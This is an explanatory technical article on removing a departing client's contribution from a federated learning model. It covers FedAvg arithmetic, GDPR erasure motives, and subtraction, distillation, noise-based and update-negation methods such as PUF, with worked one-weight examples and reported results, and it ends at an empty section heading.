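# Removing a client's contribution from a federated model by negating its updates

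## How federated training builds a shared model, and what it means to remove a client

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with their owners. A central server coordinates the participants, called clients, which train copies of the model on their own data and send back only the changed model. Clients may be very large numbers of phones and watches, or a small group of banks or hospitals. In a briefing written with the European Data Protection Supervisor, the Spanish data protection agency, AEPD (2025), gives speech recognition as an example of the first kind and, as an example of the second, a brain-tumour project for which no single site held enough data.

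Federated unlearning is the attempt to remove a client's contribution from the shared model. One family of methods tries to reverse that contribution by subtracting the updates the client sent, negating a new update, using gradient ascent to raise the loss on the client's data, or subtracting a "task vector", the change in the model's weights from fine-tuning on those data. All four methods depend on the arithmetic of an ordinary training round.

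### One round of federated averaging

*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the standard procedure, federated averaging (FedAvg). The model is a long list of numbers called weights, written $w$. Round $t$ goes as follows.

1. The server picks a random subset $S_t$ of the clients and sends each of them the current global weights $w_t$.
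2. Each chosen client $k$ trains on its own $n_k$ examples. It takes a small batch, computes the gradient of the loss (the direction in which the model's error grows fastest), moves the weights a short step the opposite way, and carries on like this for one or more passes through its data.
3. The client sends the resulting weights $w_t^k$ to the server.
4. The server averages what it receives, counting each client in proportion to its number of examples:

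$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_t^k, \qquad n = \sum_{k \in S_t} n_k$$

Averaging neural networks doesn't always produce a good model. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit recognisers from different random starting points, and the averaged model performed very poorly. When both started from the same point, the averaged model had a lower loss on the full training set than either network alone. FedAvg meets this condition because every client in a round starts from $w_t$.

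The common starting point also gives a natural measure of what each client did. A client's update is the displacement $\Delta_t^k = w_t^k - w_t$. Since the fractions $n_k/n$ add up to one, the average of the weights equals the old weights plus the average of the updates:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_t^k = w_t - \eta_s(-\Delta_t), \qquad \eta_s = 1$$

Here $\Delta_t$ is the averaged update and $\eta_s$ is the server's learning rate. For example, suppose a model has a single weight, currently 1.0. Client A has 30 examples and returns 1.4; client B has 10 and returns 0.6. The average of the returned weights, weighted by number of examples, is 0.75 × 1.4 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 1.2. The updates are +0.4 and −0.4, and their weighted average is +0.2. With $\eta_s = 1$, adding this to the current weight also gives 1.0 + 0.2 = 1.2.

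The right-hand side of the formula has the form of gradient descent, which subtracts a learning rate times a gradient. Here $-\Delta_t$ takes the place of the gradient, and *Adaptive Federated Optimization* (Reddi, Charles and colleagues, 2020) calls it a pseudo-gradient. (*A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) traces the idea to earlier work on distributed speech recognition and meta-learning.) *FDA-Opt* (2025) explains that it is "pseudo" because it isn't computed by differentiating a loss. If each client takes exactly one step on its full dataset with learning rate $\eta$, its update is $-\eta$ times its true gradient at $w_t$. With more steps, the client computes each later gradient at a point it has already moved to, and the sum of those steps need not match the gradient at $w_t$. So negating an update is only roughly the same as taking a gradient step up the client's loss.

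The server can treat $-\Delta_t$ as a gradient and pass it to any gradient-based optimiser. Reddi and colleagues tried momentum, which keeps a running average of past updates, and the adaptive methods Adagrad, Adam and Yogi, which also rescale each weight's step by the size of past updates to that weight. They proved convergence for the adaptive methods, assuming smooth losses and bounded gradients and variance. The choice of optimiser affects removal. Under plain averaging, client $k$ adds exactly $(n_k/n)\Delta_t^k$ to the global weights in round $t$. Under momentum, the same update also changes the weights in later rounds, and under Adam the size of its effect depends on the other clients' updates.

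### Why a client may have to be removed

One reason is legal. Article 17 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law (formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016)), gives people a right to have an organisation erase their personal data. *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, lists exceptions that include legal claims, public health and scientific research. Regulators are pursuing the issue, and the European Data Protection Board, EDPB (2026), listed seven recurring issues after a coordinated action on erasure in 2025. Velli (2024) notes that an authority can also order the deletion of unlawfully processed data without a request.

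Erasure rights apply to a trained model as well as to its dataset if the model is not anonymous, according to the French regulator in CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026). Under the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of extracting those data, or of obtaining them through queries, is insignificant. CNIL adds that the cost of retraining can make a request disproportionate, but lawyers disagree about this. *Models in the dark* (Graßhoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) reports that retraining from scratch is widely regarded as the most compliant response, and contrasts CNIL's view with that of Juliussen and colleagues, who argue that Article 17 entitles a person to demand retraining. Cheaper, approximate methods don't settle the dispute, because they can leave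 residual effects and, as Graßhoff and colleagues point out, organisations have no standard way to check for them.

The GDPR right to erasure belongs to individual people. If the client is somebody's phone, removing the client is nearly the same as honouring that person's request. If the client is a hospital, a patient's request covers only that patient's records, and the whole hospital is more likely to be removed because it has withdrawn from the project.

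Security is the other main reason to remove a client. A client can train on false examples or tamper with its update before sending it. AEPD lists both as threats to the integrity of federated models. Some clients plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model give a chosen wrong answer whenever a certain pattern appears in the input. The operator may discover this only after many rounds of averaging. *SoK* (Jeong, Ma and Houmansadr, 2024) adds the case of a client whose data are merely faulty or out of date. An operator removing an attacker can't count on its help, which rules out methods that need the departing client to compute something honestly.

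### Why the contribution does not come out in one piece

All the clients in a federated model adjust one shared set of weights, so the model has no separate row for each client that somebody could delete, as a database does for each person. CNIL calls the contribution of each piece of training data "diffuse" and notes that methods for tracing it are still being researched.

The problem gets worse over successive rounds. In the one-weight model, suppose that local training always moves client A's weight 40% of the way towards 2.0, the value that suits its data, as it did when the weight went from 1.0 to 1.4. After averaging with B, the global weight is 1.2, so A's next update is 0.4 × 0.8 = +0.32. If B had never joined, the global weight would have been 1.4 and A's next update +0.24. B has therefore influenced an update that A computed on its own data, even if B was absent from that round.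 Romandini, Mora and colleagues (2024) conclude more generally in *Federated Unlearning* that rolling the model back to the round in which the client took part, and leaving out its update, invalidates every aggregation since.

The server may not have the records needed for such a rollback. McMahan and colleagues recommended discarding updates after applying them because they saw no reason to keep them. Some systems also use cryptography so that the server can read only the clients' combined update.

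Continuing to train after a client leaves can be enough to remove its influence, depending on how similar the clients' data is. Romandini and colleagues simulated 500 clients over 100 rounds, with 4% of them taking part in each round and one client leaving at round 50. When all clients had similar data, the model at round 100 was still measurably better on the departed client's training examples than a model trained without that client. When clients had very different data, this gap closed within a few rounds. The server cannot inspect the clients' data to find out whether waiting will work.

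### The retrained model as the standard

Deleting a client's stored data does not undo what the model learned from them. *Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks* (Ng, Daluwatta and colleagues, 2026) describes the goal of unlearning as a model that behaves as if the client had never contributed. This is the retrained model, which the federation would get by training from scratch with only the retained clients. The retained clients are all the clients except the target client, whose influence is to be removed.

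Training involves chance (which clients the server picks, the order of the batches), so two retraining runs give different weights, and the comparison has to be between distributions. Romandini and colleagues write the condition as

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(g(w^{u}),\, g(w^{r})\big) < \varepsilon$$

where $w^u$ is the unlearned model, $w^r$ the retrained one, and $g$ any function an observer might use to extract information about the removed data. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution lies from another. A value of zero means that the observer cannot tell the two apart; a small $\varepsilon$ allows approximate success.

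Retraining meets the condition by definition, but it discards all the computation so far and needs the retained clients to participate again, which may not happen, particularly if they are phones. Researchers therefore train the retrained model in experiments, as a basis for comparison. An operator in the field usually can't make that comparison, because an operator who had the retrained model would use it.

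A model can do worse on the target client's data without having forgotten that client more thoroughly, as an experiment by Romandini and colleagues shows. They fine-tuned a pretrained image classifier for 100 rounds on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, divided so that every client held a similar mix.

| Training | Accuracy on the target client's training images | Accuracy on test images no client held |
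|---|---|---|
| With the target client | 87.00% | 78.72% |
| Without the target client | 76.80% | 79.37% |

The model trained without the client still classifies 76.80% of that client's images correctly, because it learned what a bicycle looks like from other clients' images. The trace that the client left is the gap between this figure and the 87.00% accuracy of the model trained with the client, so successful removal should lower accuracy to 76.80% and no further. If a method lowered it to 20%, the model would either have lost knowledge of bicycles that the retained clients taught it, or have learned to recognize these particular photographs and misclassify them, which isn't forgetting. Doing worse on the target client's data than the retrained model does is called over-forgetting, and it is an error just as leaving a trace is.

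The score to aim for on the target client's data also changes from client to client. In *Federated Unlearning Made Practical*, Mora, Mazzocca and colleagues (2025) trained a different network on CIFAR-100 with ten clients. When the clients' images were alike, the retrained model scored 58.01% on the target client's data and 58.32% on test images. When each client held a skewed selection of categories, it averaged 33.52% on the target client's data but 51.02% on test images, because the retained clients had fewer examples of what the target client mostly held.

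### The basic measures

Three measures recur in the experiments, and the retrained model supplies the reference value for each.

Forget accuracy, shown in the middle column of the table above, is the share of the target client's training examples that the model classifies correctly.

To measure backdoor success rate, experimenters have the target client plant a trigger, such as a few altered pixels paired with a wrong label, and then count how often the model gives that label to inputs carrying the trigger. A low rate is the goal only because the retrained model also has a low rate, since no honest client's data link the pixels to the label.

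A membership inference attack guesses from a model's outputs whether an example was in its training data. One simple version says yes whenever the model's loss on the example is below its average training loss. In Mora and colleagues' experiment with similar clients, this attack flagged 71.42% of the target client's examples as training data in the original model. It also flagged 48.86% of them in the retrained model, which had never used any. So zero is the wrong target here too. (All three measures have weaknesses, which bear on how far anyone can verify a removal.)

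### Clients, examples and classes

Removing a client means removing the effect of its entire dataset. When only individual examples are removed, the client stays in the federation, and the reference model is one trained on all the data except those examples. Removing a class means removing the effect of every example with a given label, whichever clients hold them.

Successful class removal should reduce the model's accuracy on that class to about zero. For example, a model retrained without any pictures labelled "bicycle" would not learn to use that label. Removing a client should not have this effect for most clients, because other clients' data cover the same categories. The two tasks coincide only when one client holds every example of a class, in which case retraining without that client would produce near-zero accuracy on its data.

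## Subtracting the updates a client sent during training

If the server has kept the updates that each client sent, it can add up the target client's and subtract the total from the final weights. Whether this removes the client's contribution depends on what "contribution" means. In one sense it is the sum of everything the client added to the global weights. For a target client $c$ with share $p_c$ of the average, over $T$ rounds, that sum is

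$$C = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} p_c\,\Delta_t^c$$

In another sense it is the difference that the client's presence made to the final model:

$$D = w_T - w_T^{r}$$

Here $w_T^{r}$ is the retrained model after the same number of rounds, from the same starting weights and with the same random choices. Computing $C$ takes only addition, but subtracting it gives the retrained model only if $C$ equals $D$. The two usually differ because the target client also changed what the other clients sent. Fraboni, Van Waerebeke and colleagues (2024), in *SIFU*, treat the length of $D$ as the ideal measure of a client's influence, but note that a server can't feasibly compute it for every client during ordinary training.

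### Undoing logged updates

Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh (2020) proposed this kind of subtraction in *Amnesiac Machine Learning* for models trained in one place. The model's owner logs which examples were in each batch and how each batch changed the weights. To remove an example, the owner subtracts the changes made by every batch that contained it. Graves and colleagues acknowledge that the result differs from retraining, because later changes still depend on weights that the subtracted batches had altered.

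They found that accuracy stayed close to its original level when they undid 1% of the batches or fewer, and dropped quickly beyond that. In one test on CIFAR-100, they undid about 6% of the batches, and accuracy on the other data fell until they trained a little more. A federated client can easily exceed these shares. If ten equal clients all take part in every round, each supplies a tenth of the updates.

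Wu, Zhu and Mitra (2022), in *Federated Unlearning with Knowledge Distillation*, applied subtraction to whole clients. With $N$ clients of equal weight, their server computes

$$w' = w_T - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\Delta_t^c$$

They expected the subtraction to damage the model, so they added a repair step called knowledge distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another's outputs. The original global model acts as the teacher and the damaged model as the student. The server can do this without any client taking part. It feeds both models unlabelled images and trains the student to match the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each class. Those probabilities carry more information than a label would. For a handwritten 7, for example, the teacher might also assign some probability to 1 and 9. A "temperature" setting flattens the probabilities during this training so that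 the smaller ones count for more.

To test the method, Wu and colleagues had the target client plant a backdoor, such as one that made the model label trucks as cars whenever a certain pixel pattern appeared. They used ten clients for MNIST (handwritten digits) and for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten categories), and five for GTSRB (German traffic signs). The distillation images came from outside the clients' datasets, and there were as many of them as in one client's dataset. Each cell below gives test accuracy followed by backdoor success rate, in per cent.

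| Model | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 98.0 / 99.7 | 80.8 / 99.4 | 93.0 / 100 |
| After subtraction | 52.2 / 0 | 10.0 / 0 | 3.9 / 0 |
| After distillation | 97.7 / 0 | 78.8 / 6.4 | 92.1 / 0 |
| Retrained | 98.2 / 0 | 79.5 / 7.0 | 92.7 / 0 |

On CIFAR-10, subtraction left a model no better than guessing. Its backdoor success rate of zero is therefore weak evidence of removal, since a model that can't recognise anything won't respond to a trigger either. The rate after distillation is more informative. It was 6.4%, compared with 7.0% for the retrained model, and Wu and colleagues attribute both to ordinary confusion between trucks and cars.

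The teacher model still contains the target client's contribution, and because the subtraction destroys nearly all accuracy, the student must learn most of what it needs from that teacher. The backdoor doesn't transfer because none of the distillation images carries the trigger. But whatever the model learned from the target client about ordinary photographs affects the teacher's answers to them, and the student learns those answers. Wu and colleagues infer that private information won't transfer as long as the server avoids the client's own data, but they tested only backdoors, which are unusually easy to keep from transferring this way.

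Huynh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) object in *Fast-FedUL* that distillation needs extra training and access to clients' data. Wu and colleagues' experiment didn't need clients' data, but the server does need suitable images. These are easy to get for traffic signs but may be hard to get for brain scans.

### Why the sum of updates is not the difference the client made

A model with one weight shows where the damage comes from. The weight starts at 0, and two clients count equally in the average. In every round, each client moves the weight halfway towards the value that best fits its data, which is 2 for the retained client and 10 for the target client.

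| Round | Weight at start | Retained client's update | Target client's update | Weight after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +1 | +5 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | −0.5 | +3.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | −1.25 | +2.75 | 5.25 |

The target client's updates add up to 11.25, and at half weight they contributed $C$ = 5.625. Subtracting this from 5.25 gives −0.375, although neither client was training toward a negative weight. If the retained client had trained alone, the weight would have gone from 0 to 1, 1.5 and then 1.75. The target client therefore raised the final weight by $D$ = 5.25 − 1.75 = 3.5, so subtracting $C$ removes 2.125 too much.

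Most of the error comes from path dependence. The weight was above 2 after the first round, so in the next two rounds the retained client's updates lowered it while the target client's raised it. Subtraction removes the target client's updates but leaves the downward updates that were made in response to them. This part of the error can be measured separately by comparing the result with a run in which the target client stayed in the federation but always sent an update of zero. The retained client's updates would still have counted for half, moving the weight to 0.5, 0.875 and 1.156 over the three rounds. Subtraction misses the last of these values by 1.531.

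The remaining 0.594 comes from the averaging weights. In real retraining, the retained client has a weight of 1 instead of 1/2, so the model reaches 1.75 in three rounds rather than 1.156.

Wu and colleagues considered correcting the averaging weights by dividing by $N-1$ instead of $N$:

$$w' = w_0 + \frac{N}{N-1}\sum_t \Delta_t - \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_t \Delta_t^c$$

where $\Delta_t$ is the averaged update. They decided against it because the factor $N/(N-1)$ rescales the global update even in rounds where the target client sent almost nothing, and that pushes the model further off course. They preferred what they call a lazy learning strategy, which treats the client as present but silent. The one-weight model bears them out: the corrected formula gives −0.75, which is worse than −0.375, because it doubles the retained client's misdirected updates.

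More training increases the error. If the two clients keep training, the weight settles near 6, where the target client sends +2 and the retained client sends −2. These updates cancel in the average, so the model stops changing, but $C$ keeps growing by 1 per round. After ten rounds, subtraction gives −7.0, while the retrained weight is 2.0. Wu and colleagues saw a milder effect on MNIST, where accuracy after subtraction never exceeded 60% and tended to fall slightly the later in training they applied it.

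### When subtraction is nearly exact

Thudi, Deza and colleagues (2021), in *Unrolling SGD*, worked out the path-dependent error for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the batch-by-batch training that clients also run locally. Write $g_i$ for the gradient on batch $i$ and $H_i$ for the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. Both are taken at the starting weights $w_0$, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The first step moves the weights by $-\eta g_0$. The second gradient, computed at the new position, is then approximately $g_1 - \eta H_1 g_0$, so that

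$$w_2 \approx w_0 - \eta(g_0 + g_1) + \eta^2 H_1 g_0$$

After $t$ steps, leaving out higher powers of $\eta$, the same expansion gives

$$w_t \approx w_0 - \eta\sum_{i=0}^{t-1} g_i + \eta^2\sum_{i=1}^{t-1} H_i \sum_{j=0}^{i-1} g_j$$

Each batch has its own term in the first sum, and the order of the batches doesn't matter. Adding an example's gradients back removes it from this sum, which Thudi and colleagues call single-gradient unlearning. The double sum contains the effect of each step on all later ones, so an example used early in training contributes to the gradient that each later Hessian multiplies. Thudi and colleagues counted at least $t-1$ terms involving any one example, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient. With batches of one example, finding and removing them all would take as much computation as retraining.

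They therefore leave the double sum in place and estimate its size. At a fixed learning rate their estimate is proportional to

$$(t-1)\,\sigma\,\lVert w_t - w_0\rVert$$

where $\sigma$ is the average over training of the Hessian's largest singular value, a measure of how curved the loss is. The error vanishes if training took a single step or if the loss has no curvature. Otherwise it grows with the number of steps and the distance the weights have travelled. To check this, they removed the first batch from a ResNet-18 image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and measured how far the result lay from a model trained without that batch. As they varied the number of steps, the estimate and the true distance had correlations of 0.93 and 0.97 at two different stages of training.

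The estimate also suggests a way to prepare for removal during training. Thudi and colleagues added a penalty to the loss to keep the weights from moving far. For a language model learning to classify film reviews, the penalty cut the distance to the retrained model from 4.35 to 0.57 and left accuracy at about 92%. Image classifiers lost more accuracy. A penalty that reduced a ResNet-18's estimated error by about a quarter also lowered its accuracy from 77.1% to 73.2%.

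Graves and colleagues reported that a membership inference attack found 97% of the target examples in the original model and none immediately after amnesiac unlearning subtracted the updates. In a second experiment, Thudi and colleagues applied amnesiac unlearning to 27 models and compared a score of membership risk with the distance from the retrained weights. The correlations were −0.29 and −0.02 on their two datasets. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence that subtraction has come close to retraining, at least as measured by distance between weights.

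The path-dependent part of the error is small if the target client took part in only a few rounds near the end of training, or if the model changed little after the client joined. A single late round is close to the best case. This part of the error is large if the client helped to train a network from scratch.

The averaging error behaves differently, because it remains large relative to the retrained value even when the weights have moved little. If the two clients in the one-weight model move 1% of the way to their preferred values each round instead of halfway, subtraction gives 0.0291 after three rounds. This is very near the 0.0299 that the retained client would reach at half weight, but only about half the retrained value of 0.0594. Dividing by $N-1$ gives 0.0582, which is much closer. So the correction that Wu and colleagues rejected is more accurate when the weights have moved little,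 but less accurate when clients with conflicting preferred values have trained together for many rounds. With a hundred equal clients, the correction factor is only 1.01, so the choice matters less.

### Estimating how the other clients would have trained

Fast-FedUL, the method of Huynh and colleagues, tries to calculate the path-dependent error, which they call skew, and remove it along with the target client's updates. It goes back through the stored history and estimates how much the target client had shifted the model in each round, and how much that shift changed the update each client sent.

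The one-weight model shows how such a correction could work. Each increase of 1 in the global weight lowers the retained client's update by 0.5. At the start of the second round the weight was 3, but it would have been 0.5 if the target client had been silent. The server therefore adds 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25 to the stored update of −0.5 and gets +0.75. This update counts for half, so it moves the global weight from 0.5 to 0.875, exactly where it would have been if the target client had been silent. The same correction in the third round gives 1.156.

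For a neural network, the server doesn't know that slope, which would be a very large matrix that varies with the model's parameters. Huynh and colleagues instead use a Lipschitz condition, which limits how much an update can change per unit of change in the model. This limits the size of the correction but doesn't determine its direction, so the result is an estimate. They prove an upper bound on the distance between this estimate and the retrained model.

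In the Fast-FedUL backdoor experiments, the attack's success rate fell to 0.01%, main-task accuracy was as high as 98%, and the method ran 1,000 times faster than retraining. These figures are much better than those Wu and colleagues got from plain subtraction, and Fast-FedUL needs no repair afterwards. The very low backdoor rate is weaker evidence of removal than it looks, because even a model retrained without the client can show a rate of several per cent through ordinary misclassification, as the CIFAR-10 results above show.

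FedEraser, an earlier method, relies on new training by the retained clients instead of estimation. The server rebuilds the model from these clients' stored updates, using the new training to recalibrate the updates to the model being rebuilt. This deals with path dependence directly, but Wu and colleagues point out that the clients must still be reachable and still hold their old data. Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Unlearning in Collaborative Optimization*, found FedEraser five times faster than retraining, but in one of Fraboni and colleagues' tests it needed more rounds than retraining to reach a set accuracy.

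### Covering the error with noise, or going back further

*FedRecovery* (2023) uses noise to hide the error that remains after subtraction. According to the summary in thepawgrammer's *Paper Deep Dive* (2025), the server subtracts a weighted sum of "gradient residuals", which represent the client's contributions, and then adds Gaussian noise to the model's weights. The method doesn't assume that the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys), which matters because the losses of neural networks aren't convex.

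The reasoning behind the noise comes from differential privacy. If two models lie close together and each receives enough random noise, an observer who sees one of the noisy models can't reliably tell which it came from. Fraboni and colleagues give the amount. If $\Psi$ is an upper bound on the distance between the model trained with the client and the one trained without, the noise in each weight needs a standard deviation of

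$$\sigma_{\text{noise}} = \frac{\Psi}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}$$

Under the guarantee, the probability of any outcome may differ between the two cases by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, plus a small allowance $\delta$. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, the noise added to every weight must be about 9.7 times the distance bound. Removing a client with much influence on the final model would require enough noise to ruin the model.

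SIFU avoids this by going back to a time when the client had less influence. In each round the server works out how different the averaged update would have been without the client, starting from the same global weights. Call this length $\delta_s^c$ for round $s$. The server then adds up the rounds:

$$\Psi(T,c) = \sum_{s=0}^{T-1} B^{(T-s-1)K}\,\delta_s^c$$

$K$ is the number of local training steps per round, and $B$ measures how later training changes the size of an earlier difference. $B$ is below 1 if the losses are strongly convex (curved upwards everywhere by at least some minimum amount), 1 if they are merely convex, and above 1 if they are not convex.

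In the one-weight model, the target client changes each round's average by 2, and every later round halves the existing differences. Over three rounds, the remaining effects add up to 0.5 + 1 + 2 = 3.5, which equals $D$. This also shows why $C$ was too large, since $C$ counts early updates in full even though later training has undone much of their effect.

When the client leaves, the server finds the last checkpoint at which $\Psi$ was still within a preset limit, adds the noise there, and continues training with the retained clients. If the limit is strict, the server has to restart from the beginning, which amounts to retraining, but with a loose limit it can start from the final model.

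Fraboni and colleagues tested SIFU on five image datasets, with 100 clients holding 100 examples each. In one experiment, they gave each method between a quarter and a half of the original training time, then compared its accuracy with that of retraining, on both the removed clients' data and the remaining data. SIFU gave the best results on four of the five datasets. FedAccum, which also uses the stored history, left too much of the removed clients' influence in the model. Adding noise to the final model without first returning to an earlier version worked quite well on the simplest datasets, but on harder datasets such as CIFAR-10 the noise was too large for the model to recover. In a second experiment, the server handled three successive requests to remove ten clients each, and SIFU outperformed the alternatives on every dataset that used a convolutional network.

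The formal guarantee is weaker than these results suggest. The experiments set $B = 1$, which the theorem supports for convex losses, but four of the five datasets used neural networks, whose losses are generally not convex. Fraboni and colleagues justify the choice by experiment. If the theorem required $B = 1.01$ for these networks, then with ten local steps per round, a difference made 50 rounds earlier would be multiplied by about 145, and the server would have to go back almost to the start of training.

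### Estimating the difference from the final model alone

Influence functions estimate $D$ without any history. At the end of successful training the pulls of the different clients balance. Take one client away, and the gradient of the remaining clients' loss shows which way the model would now move. Dividing this gradient by the curvature gives the length of the step:

$$w' = w - H_r^{-1}\,\nabla L_r(w)$$

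where $L_r$ is the retained clients' loss and $H_r$ its Hessian. If the loss is exactly quadratic, one step is enough. In the one-weight model, once training has settled at 6, it leads straight to 2. For a large network the Hessian is far too big to write down, let alone invert.

Mahdavi and colleagues get round this with conjugate gradients, a procedure that solves for the step using only products of the Hessian with a vector. They run ten iterations, each costing roughly as much as two gradient computations. Their formula uses the gradient on the removed data, and it has the wrong sign for removal:

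$$\Delta w = -H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(w; D_u)$$

where $D_u$ is the removed data. At the balance point the removed client's gradient is opposite to that of the retained clients, so the minus sign has to become a plus. As printed, the step lowers the loss on the data it is meant to remove. In the one-weight model it would take the weight from 6 towards the target client's 10.

They removed one of ten clients from a CIFAR-10 model. Test accuracy fell from 71.76% to 71.16%, compared with 70.79% for the retrained model. (The abstract lists 71.76% for the retrained model, but the results table lists it for the original.) These accuracies are too close to show whether anything was removed. Membership inference success fell from 0.850 to 0.499, almost exactly the retrained model's 0.500, but the backdoor's success rate fell only from 84.35% to 71.37%, while retraining reduced it to 9.64%. The method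 took 4.34 seconds, and retraining took 1,868 seconds.

A limit on the step size helps explain why the backdoor survived. The algorithm caps each client's change at 1% of the length of the weight vector, and the server then scales it down by the client's share of the data, so most of the model stays as it was. Mahdavi and colleagues suggest the method as a first defence against backdoors, followed by retraining. But the target client does the computation, so the method would need an attacker's cooperation.

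### The cost of keeping a history

All these methods except influence functions need records that McMahan and colleagues advised servers to discard. Each update is as large as the model. For a ResNet-18 with 11 million weights at four bytes each, one update takes 44 megabytes, and the full history of ten clients over 20 rounds takes 8.8 gigabytes. For a model with a billion weights, the same history would take 800 gigabytes. Graves and colleagues argue that storage on this scale is usually cheaper than retraining a large model, and that an owner only needs to log batches containing data that someone might ask to remove. *Subspace Based Federated Unlearning* says that storing histories may be impractical where resources are limited.

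The methods differ greatly in what they must store. Plain subtraction uses only the total of each client's updates, so the server could keep one running sum per client. In the ResNet-18 case, these sums take up 440 megabytes regardless of the number of rounds. SIFU needs about the same space because it stores one checkpoint per client, plus one number per client per round. FedEraser and Fast-FedUL need updates from individual rounds. To save space, Fast-FedUL stores only a sample of the updates from each round, chosen so that their weighted sum approximates the sum of all the updates.

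Stored updates are also a privacy risk. *Verifiably Forgotten?* (2025) describes attacks that reconstruct training data from shared gradients, and others that reconstruct forgotten data by comparing a model before and after unlearning. Plain subtraction is especially vulnerable to the second kind of attack because the difference between the two models is $C$, the departing client's total weighted update. Anyone who has both models can compute $C$, although repairing the model by distillation would blur it.

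The server cannot store individual updates when cryptography lets it read only the combined update. SIFU can still work in that setting because each client can calculate its own $\delta_s^c$ from the new global weights and the weights it returned, and report only that number, which the server has to trust. A server that has stored no updates can instead ask the departing client for one new update and negate it.

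## Negating a new update from the departing client

Mora and colleagues released a method of this kind, PUF, in April 2025. It is named after the negated pseudo-gradient updates it uses for federated unlearning. The target client trains the current global model on its own data, as in any other round, and sends back the update. The server multiplies this update by an unlearning coefficient and subtracts it instead of adding it. The retained clients then continue training without the target client. The server needs no stored history and no data of its own, and the target client's last round requires no more computation from it than an ordinary one.

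### Two ways to run the last round

In what Mora and colleagues call a special round, only the departing clients train. Let $S^-$ be the set of departing clients, $n_j$ the number of examples client $j$ holds, and $n$ the number held by everyone taking part in that round. The server averages the departing clients' updates and subtracts the result:

$$\Delta_t^- = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j\in S^-} n_j\,\Delta_t^j, \qquad w' = w_t - \eta_u\,\Delta_t^-$$

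Here $\eta_u$ is the unlearning coefficient. In a regular round the retained clients train at the same time, and the server adds their averaged update $\Delta_t^+$ as usual:

$$w' = w_t + \eta_r\,\Delta_t^+ - \eta_u\,\Delta_t^-$$

Mora and colleagues set $\eta_r$ to 1 and, after some tuning, set $\eta_u$ to 2 for special rounds and 20 for regular ones. With ten equal clients, one of them departing, the server subtracts twice the departing client's update in either type of round. In a special round, $n$ counts only that client's examples, so its update has full weight and is multiplied by 2. In a regular round, the update makes up a tenth of the average, and 20 × 1/10 is also 2. Ordinary training would have added a tenth of the update, so the departing client's last update has twenty times the weight of any earlier one.

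In the one-weight model, training had settled at 6. The target client now trains once more, moves halfway to its preferred value of 10 and sends an update of +2. A special round with a coefficient of 2 gives 6 − 4 = 2, which matches the retrained value only by luck. With nine retained clients that all have a preferred value of 2, training would settle at 2.8 and the target client's update would be +3.6, so the same coefficient would give −4.4 instead of 2.

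The client can also flip the update's sign itself before sending it. This suits systems in which cryptography lets the server read only the combined update, because the server can then add up the updates in a regular round as usual.

### How a negated update differs from gradient ascent

After a single step on its full dataset, the target client's update is $-\eta\nabla F_c(w_t)$, where $F_c$ is the average loss on its data. Subtracting this update gives

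$$w' = w_t + \eta_u\,\eta\,\nabla F_c(w_t)$$

which is one step of gradient ascent with learning rate $\eta_u\eta$.

Clients usually take many more steps than one. When Mora and colleagues divided CIFAR-100 evenly, each client held 5,000 images and trained in batches of 32, so a single pass through its data took about 157 steps. Nguyen and Pham (2026), in *Not All Retained Clients Are Equal*, write local training as a chain of $E$ steps, each starting where the last one ended:

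$$w^{(0)} = w_t, \qquad w^{(e)} = w^{(e-1)} - \eta\,\nabla F_c\big(w^{(e-1)}\big)$$

Adding up the steps gives the update, and negating it gives

$$-\Delta_t^c = \eta\sum_{e=0}^{E-1}\nabla F_c\big(w^{(e)}\big)$$

The client computes these gradients at points where its loss is progressively lower, whereas gradient ascent computes them at points where the loss is progressively higher. For small learning rates, the negated update and the ascent update differ by about $\eta^2E(E-1)H\nabla F_c(w_t)$, where $H$ is the Hessian of the client's loss and $E$ is the number of steps. They are identical for one step, and the difference grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

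The difference soon becomes large. For example, the target client in the one-weight model could have the loss $\tfrac12(w-10)^2$, with the weight starting at 6 and a learning rate of 0.2. Each descent step would then close a fifth of the remaining distance to 10, and each ascent step would widen that distance by a fifth.

| Local steps | Change from subtracting the update once | Change from gradient ascent |
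|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.80 | −0.80 |
| 5 | −2.69 | −5.95 |
| 10 | −3.57 | −20.77 |
| 20 | −3.95 | −149.35 |

In this example, the client's update can't exceed 4, the distance from the current weight to the value the client prefers, however long it trains. Mora and colleagues regard this bound as PUF's main technical advantage over gradient ascent. Most losses have no upper bound, so gradient ascent can diverge and ruin the model unless someone limits the gradients or the distance the weights move, and tunes those limits.

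A bounded step can still badly damage the model. Local training moves the departing client's model in a direction that lowers its loss. The server then moves the global model twice as far in the opposite direction, to a point where no gradient has been computed, and the client's loss there may be much higher than the slope at $w_t$ would suggest. The retained clients' loss may also rise. PUF therefore still needs recovery training.

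How closely negating an update matches gradient ascent also depends on the client's optimiser. For their vision transformer, Mora and colleagues used AdamW, which rescales each weight's step according to the size of its recent gradients. Even a single AdamW step is not a multiple of the gradient, so negating it only roughly approximates a step of gradient ascent.

### What the new update measures

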